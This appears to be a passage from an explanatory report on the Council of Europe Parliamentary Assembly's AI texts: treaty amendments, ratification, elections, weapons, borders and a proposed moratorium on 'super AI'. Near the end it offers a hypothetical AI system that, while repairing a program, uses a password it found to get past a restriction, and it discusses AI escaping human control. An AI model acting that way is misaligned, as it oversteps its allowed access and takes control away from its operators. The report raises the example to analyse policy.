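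None of the eleven amendments deals with private actors. Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen a compromise that had been so hard to reach. The Assembly instead called on all Council of Europe member states to declare that they would apply the treaty fully to private actors, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would gradually persuade others to do the same.

The amendments concerned other parts of the treaty. The table compares them with the text the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, and combines the two amendments on the environment.

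| Subject | What the Assembly proposed | What the final treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| National security (Article 3.2) | States may restrict the treaty where necessary | States need not apply the treaty |
| National defence (Article 3.4) | Delete the exemption and use the same test as for national security | Defence is outside the treaty |
| Elections (Article 5.1) | Name "free and fair elections" among the things to protect | The article does not name them |
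| Health and environment (new article, Article 16) | A duty to preserve both, and attention to the environment in risk management | Mentions in the preamble and, for the environment, in the article on public consultation |
| Courts (Article 14) | Mention judicial authorities or judicial review | People can complain to "competent authorities" |
| Human review (Article 15.1) | Name it as a safeguard | Safeguards must be effective, but human review is not named |
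| Bans and moratoria (Article 16.4) | States must set up mechanisms for imposing bans, moratoria or limits | States must assess whether such measures are needed |
| Whistle-blowers (new article) | States must protect them | No article |
| Oversight bodies (Article 26.2) | List their powers, including investigating and acting on complaints | They must have the necessary powers, which the article does not list |
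| Parliaments (new article) | Invite national parliaments and the Assembly to follow implementation | No article |

The Assembly was asking negotiators to restore text they had already removed from earlier drafts: provisions on whistle-blowers, human review, and health and the environment, as well as stronger wording on bans. Negotiators did make small corrections of language after March, but governments were unlikely to put the removed text back in the four weeks between the opinion and adoption.

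The explanatory report mentions free and fair elections as an example of what states may wish to protect. The draft version had already mentioned them, so this was not a concession to the Assembly.

The national security amendment would have made the greatest practical difference. Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI to decide whom to put under surveillance. Under the final text, the agency must still follow international human rights law, but the state does not have to apply the treaty's rules on risk assessment or remedies to that system, or report on the exemption. Under the Assembly's version, the treaty would have applied unless restricting it was necessary. Both versions cover ordinary police work when national security is not at stake.

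Negotiators based the defence exemption on the Council of Europe's Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. Ævarsdóttir replied that human rights treaties still apply when military activities interfere with people's rights. Her case against the national security exemption was stronger, because the Statute does not exclude national security.

The Assembly asked that states have a way to restrict uses of AI considered incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but even its wording would not have banned any particular use. Amnesty International had asked for clear limits on practices such as facial recognition in public places and predictive policing. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, also criticised the lack of "red lines".

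The failure of the amendment on parliaments at this stage is perhaps the most revealing, because the amendment would have placed almost no burden on governments. It required them only to invite parliaments to take part in reviewing the treaty. Ævarsdóttir modelled it on an article in the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women.

### Have states applied the treaty fully to companies?

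By October 2026, only three signatories had made declarations about private actors, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Not all of them follow the Assembly's advice.

When Norway signed the treaty in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors, exactly as the Assembly wanted. Ukraine, one of the Council of Europe members the Assembly had addressed, signed in May 2025 and chose "other appropriate measures" without saying what they would be.

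The EU's declaration, made when it ratified in May 2026, is harder to classify. The EU says it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union, but "through the implementation of" its AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute. This is formally the option the Assembly preferred, but in practice how well it protects people depends on the AI Act, which reserves its strictest requirements for certain kinds of system. The EU can reasonably answer that the treaty also lets states adjust their measures to the level of risk.

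That answer is less convincing if the AI Act is not working. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that governments have repeatedly delayed the Act's implementation and that enforcing it against the leading developers is politically fragile.

The other 18 signatories do not have to choose until they ratify. Of the 15 Council of Europe member states that have signed, only Norway has promised full application so far.

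### Who has joined?

The treaty had 21 signatories in October 2026. They were 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, and five countries from outside the organisation (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). The most recent was Albania, which signed on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately. Of the other 19 Council of Europe states, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed.

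Ratification is much further behind. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, as Wahl (2025) explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so at least four more are needed. If EU countries continue to leave ratification to the EU, the three member states will have to come from the Council's 19 non-EU members.

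The global reach that was supposed to justify the compromise on companies is also limited. Of the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty, five have signed and none has ratified. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the 11 were Latin American and none was African. Uruguay is the only Latin American signatory. The United States signed on the first day, but Leicht doubts that international agreements can constrain a US government that considers control over its own AI development strategically essential.

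This delay also weakens the Assembly's fallback plan, which relied on the Conference of the Parties to press states that treat companies leniently. The Conference cannot begin that work until the treaty enters into force, and each state's reporting deadline is counted from the date it becomes a party.

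## What has the Assembly said on elections, weapons, borders and superintelligence?

Governments kept national defence out of the Framework Convention and wrote few rules into it for particular uses of AI. The Assembly can address more subjects because its texts are not binding, and it has taken positions on autonomous weapons, asylum decisions and, in June 2026, AI that might escape human control. It was firmest on weapons and borders, where it named uses that states should prohibit. It thinks "super AI" could be disastrous, but it asked states only to consider a moratorium.

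### Disinformation and elections

The Assembly first treated online disinformation mainly as a fault in how social media work. In Resolution 2281 (2019), *Social media: social threads or threats to human rights?*, it worried that the algorithms that choose what people see could confine users to opinions they already hold, and it wanted companies to design algorithms that encourage a variety of views. It paid more attention to foreign meddling in elections in Resolution 2326 (2020), *Democracy hacked? How to respond?*, and foreign interference was the main subject of Resolution 2593 (2025). The Assembly adopted a recommendation alongside the 2025 resolution, so this time the Committee of Ministers had to reply.

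Two recent elections explain the change. Bergamini (2026) reports in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the November 2024 presidential election because of digital manipulation on social media, most probably by a foreign power. She also reports that Russia spent the equivalent of more than 1% of Moldova's GDP on disinformation around that country's parliamentary election of September 2025.

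Neither case shows how much AI contributed, because Bergamini does not separate its effect from that of money, fake accounts and the platforms' recommendation systems. Denitsa Sacheva, a Bulgarian member, was more careful in the June 2026 debate, saying that AI did not create such threats but made manipulation faster, cheaper and more sophisticated (Assembly verbatim record, 2026).

The evidence about chatbots is more direct. Bergamini cites a study in Canada and the United States in which chatbots could persuade people to change how they meant to vote. She also cites the Dutch data protection authority, which warned before the October 2025 election that chatbots gave unreliable and clearly biased voting advice. Marie-Christine Dalloz told the Assembly that 16% of people in a French survey, and 22% of those aged 18 to 24, had relied on chatbots to choose a candidate.

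A foreign state can influence these voters without contacting them. Szymon Hołownia of Poland described Russian outlets that publish thousands of false stories, which AI models then learn from. He compared this to poisoning a water source instead of the bottles.

In June 2026 the Assembly asked states for measures against deepfakes, such as mandatory fact-checking and watermarking on social media. A watermark can show that a video came from an AI tool, but only if the tool adds one, and a hostile government can use a tool that doesn't. Watermarks also don't help someone who gets biased advice in a private conversation with a chatbot. For that case, the Assembly separately asked states to ensure that chatbots used as search engines don't fall into a gap between their rules for AI and their rules for online platforms.

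José María Sánchez García, a Spanish member of the conservative group, objected that a democracy cannot control content. The Assembly did not say who would do the mandatory fact-checking or what would happen to a post that failed it, so it is unclear whether this would amount to controlling content.

A committee of experts has studied whether a legal instrument on foreign information manipulation is feasible, and ministers received the study in Chișinău in May 2026. Damien Cottier, a Swiss Liberal, told the Assembly in June that there was now a proposal to draft a convention.

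### From drones to autonomous weapons

The Assembly first addressed military AI in Resolution 2051 (2015), *Drones and targeted killings*. The resolution is mainly about states that use drones to kill suspects abroad, but the Assembly also asked states not to use automated procedures that select people for killing on the basis of their communications or other data from mass surveillance. With such procedures, software would choose the target, though a human might still fire the missile.

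In 2023 the Assembly, with Cottier as rapporteur, moved on to lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The legal argument begins with the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Outside war, a state may use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, for instance to protect someone from unlawful violence, and it must investigate the death properly. Somebody therefore has to judge whether force is necessary, and investigators have to be able to establish who was responsible, but both tasks become difficult if the weapon picks its own target.

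In armed conflict, humanitarian law also requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The Assembly therefore said states should prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons so that people keep sufficient control over them.

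The prohibition would probably cover very few weapons, because almost no army would admit to having one that nobody commanded. The regulation matters more and is harder to write. For example, a warship may have a system that shoots down incoming missiles within seconds. An officer switches it on, sets the area it covers and can stop it, but has no time to approve each shot. One government could consider that sufficient control, while another could reject the same arrangement for a weapon that attacks people.

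The 2023 text is a resolution, so the Committee of Ministers did not have to reply to it. The Assembly looked to the United Nations talks on conventional weapons, where states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. In June 2026 it returned to military AI in much weaker terms, asking states for a "comprehensive reflection" on the need to regulate all new AI technologies, including those made for national security and defence.

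### Borders and copyright

Resolution 2628 (2025), *Artificial intelligence and migration*, is one of the few AI texts in which the Assembly names uses that states should prohibit, including automated credibility assessment. Asylum seekers often have no documents to prove what happened to them, so a case can depend on whether an official believes their account. A system trained on earlier decisions would learn whom officials tended to disbelieve, and it could repeat their mistakes in every new case.

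The Assembly would also prohibit emotion recognition, in which software infers what people feel from their faces, voices or movements. Someone may look frightened at a border because they are lying, or because men in uniform once tortured them. The EU's AI Act is more permissive. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with some exceptions, but classes it as high-risk at borders, where authorities may use it if they meet certain requirements.

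The third prohibition covers profiling by nationality or ethnicity. Immigration law already treats people differently by nationality, for example in visa requirements, so the prohibition needs some interpretation. It makes most sense as a ban on authorities using nationality to predict how an individual will behave, such as whether a particular Syrian or Nigerian applicant is likely to overstay.

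The Assembly addressed creative work in Resolution 2654 (2026), *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*. Bergamini connects the subject with democracy, arguing that platforms that take journalism without protecting intellectual property weaken the business model of traditional media, and with it the quality and diversity of information. Dalloz similarly complained in the June debate that chatbots build their answers from published work whose writers are not paid for it.

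### A moratorium on "super AI"

The Assembly adopted Resolution 2662, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, on 24 June 2026. Bergamini, who had written the general report in the 2020 package, was rapporteur again. Most of the resolution covers familiar subjects such as personal data, bias, disinformation and the power of large technology companies. The Assembly is also fairly optimistic about AI, which it thinks could explain complicated policies to citizens and help large groups find common positions.

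In a single sentence, the Assembly warns that new developments could lead to a "super" AI more capable than people, which might become conscious and "escape human control, with disastrous consequences". Later in the text, it asks member and observer states to "consider" a moratorium on super AI and red lines that developers of certain technologies must not cross.

"Consider" is a mild verb for a danger that might be disastrous. The Assembly did not say which technologies need red lines, who would check that companies had stopped work on super AI, or when they could start again. This last omission is serious because a moratorium is meant to be temporary, and governments would have to know what would allow it to end. The committee also did not propose a recommendation that ministers would have to answer.

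Bergamini discusses general and super AI in three paragraphs of a chapter on geopolitics. She argues that a country with either would pose an unprecedented threat to its rivals. This might lead to a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states hold back because rivals could sabotage their AI projects. She writes that a system nobody could control would be even worse, and suggests nuclear treaties as a possible model.

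She also mentions two public appeals that went further than the Assembly did. The AI Red Lines Initiative of September 2025 called for an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this would be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

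The thin treatment may reflect whom the committee consulted. In 2025 it heard from the holder of a chair in AI and democracy, staff from Palantir, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and a lawyer from a non-profit law centre. They could speak in depth about surveillance, elections and human rights, but the committee did not invite a specialist in how humans might lose control of an AI system.

### Is today's AI "narrow"?

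Bergamini calls current AI "narrow", as the 2020 package did. She regards "general" AI, which could apply what it has learned in different contexts and match human abilities, as a future possibility, and "super" AI as a more remote one.

The label was already out of date when she wrote, since a single model could handle many kinds of work. By late 2026, such models could carry out day-long tasks on a computer with little help. They still fail in ways a competent person would not, so one can reasonably dispute whether they match human abilities in general, but they plainly apply what they have learned in different contexts. Bergamini's own report contains evidence against the label. It cites Stanford University's finding that AI has outpaced the benchmarks designed to measure it, and describes Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as apparently better than humans at finding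 computer security weaknesses.

Mythos also shows why the moratorium needs a definition of "super AI". The Assembly did not say whether the term means a system that surpasses people at some important task or one that surpasses them at nearly everything. Systems of the first kind already exist, so the Assembly is too late to stop their development. A moratorium could still prevent the second kind, but regulators would need to recognise such a system before a company finished building it.

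Bergamini is more convincing when she calls rule by a conscious super AI, instead of elected representatives, "just a hypothesis". It was still hypothetical in December 2026. The closest example in her report, Albania's "AI minister" Diella, is far from a machine government. Albania introduced Diella in September 2025 to make public procurement transparent.

However, people can lose control of an AI system that is neither conscious nor running a government. Suppose an AI system that is told to repair a program finds a password and uses it to get past a restriction. Its operators have lost control of it in a small way, whether or not it is conscious. By linking loss of control to consciousness, the Assembly made a practical engineering problem sound more speculative than it is.

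### Can Europe pause and accelerate at once?

The Assembly asks states, in a single clause, to reflect on regulating all new AI and to eliminate "the barriers to innovation in Europe". It also wants more money for chips and data centres, simpler regulation in areas where Europe has an advantage, and "greater tolerance of controlled risk-taking".

This need not contradict the moratorium, because Europe could invest in specialised applications, which the Assembly lists among its possible strengths, and still refuse to develop super AI. But the same chips, data centres and researchers can serve both kinds of work. A government that wanted to support the first and prevent the second would need to set a limit on capabilities and inspect the most advanced projects.

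The Assembly's call to remove barriers also does not identify them, so members who disagree about regulation can support it. Bergamini rejects the idea that regulation prevents innovation and thinks Europe's real problems may be fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a dislike of risk. Victoria Tiblom, a Swedish member who spoke for the conservative group, told the Assembly that Brussels mistakes "paperwork for safety" and that Europe could regulate itself into irrelevance.

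### A world body for AI

The Assembly also called on all states to consider establishing a multilateral body solely to oversee AI. It could set common standards, define a regulatory framework and co-ordinate existing organisations. The United Nations had already decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, which was due to hold its first session in July 2026. The Assembly's proposed body was closer to a regulator, but the Assembly did not mention powers to inspect or penalise companies, without which a moratorium would be hard to enforce.

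Ivan Račan, a Croatian Socialist who supported the resolution, argued in the debate that regional treaties give European states no direct control over the leading companies and their computing power, which are mostly in the United States and China. He thought that relying on a future world body to solve this problem underestimated how powerful the companies already were. Slow legislation is another obstacle. Lord Griffiths, a British member, recalled that the UK Parliament had spent five years on the Online Safety Act, and that the technology had moved on by then.

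The Assembly also encouraged national parliaments to set up permanent committees on AI. It had organised a conference with the UK Parliament on parliaments' role in AI governance, held in London on 15 and 16 December 2025. Participants exchanged experience, and the conference urged a stronger role for Europe's legislatures. Parliamentary committees can question ministers and officials before they buy AI products, even when the committees have no power to stop the foreign companies that make them.

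### The debate and the vote

The political affairs committee approved the draft unanimously on 20 May. Members added three clauses before the text was final: one on the gap between AI rules and platform rules, one on co-ordinating how signatories apply the Framework Convention, and one on reducing Europe's dependence on foreign or private AI providers. They left the wording on super AI and the moratorium unchanged.

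The proposed moratorium on super AI attracted little attention in the chamber. Bergamini opened the debate by asking her colleagues to ratify the treaty, hold developers accountable, build Europe's own technology and open real debates in national parliaments. She did not mention the moratorium. Cottier said that Europe had to create its own AI without stifling innovation, and he was not sure that a moratorium was the best way to do so, but his group supported the report. His objection would be stronger against a general pause than against one confined to super AI, which few European companies are in a position to build.

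Others questioned the premise. Sir Edward Leigh, a British Conservative, said AI was no threat to democracy and compared those who worried about it to the Luddites who feared the steam engine. Roland Rino Büchel of Switzerland pointed out that people had also once feared the printing press, radio and television. These comparisons are a fair warning against panic about deepfakes, but they do not help much with loss of control, because a printing press could not work around its restrictions. Edite Estrela, a Portuguese Socialist, worried less about machines surpassing humans in power and more about democratic institutions becoming weaker than the people who control the machines.

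No speaker that morning defended the moratorium by name. Regina Bastos of Portugal came closest. She asked what democracy would look like if AI developed itself without effective human control, and said that Anthropic had called for a pause.

The debate resumed at 3.30 that afternoon, and the Assembly adopted the resolution the same day in a vote listed in PACE's voting records. The Council of Europe's announcement, *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI* (2026), covers disinformation, bias, surveillance and the benefits of AI for democracy. It does not mention super AI or a moratorium.

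### AI and gender

The Assembly's next text on AI may concern women and girls. In May 2024 Mireille Clapot and other members tabled a motion, *Artificial intelligence and gender equality* (Clapot, 2024), which described the 2020 report on discrimination as groundwork. Estrela became rapporteur, and the Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination held a hearing with Council of Europe officials responsible for human rights and gender equality, according to a Council of Europe record.

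In late 2026 the committee warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge", as PACE reported. Biased recruitment software can reject women at every company that uses it, while a prejudiced manager affects only one company's applicants. The committee called for stronger regulation to protect women and girls from gender bias and from violence that technology makes easier. Bergamini had already pointed to the hundreds of sexually explicit deepfakes of women that people made with Grok, the AI tool built into the social media platform X.

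The text is still at the committee stage, so it is not yet the Assembly's position. Meanwhile, the Committee of Ministers, which represents member governments, has adopted one recommendation on equality throughout the life of AI systems and another on accountability for technology-facilitated violence against women and girls, according to CADE's *Council of Europe adopts recommendations on AI equality and technology-facilitated violence*. The Assembly will add little if it only repeats them. It could go further on the burden of proof, since in 2020 it asked only that victims of AI discrimination not face a "disproportionate" one.
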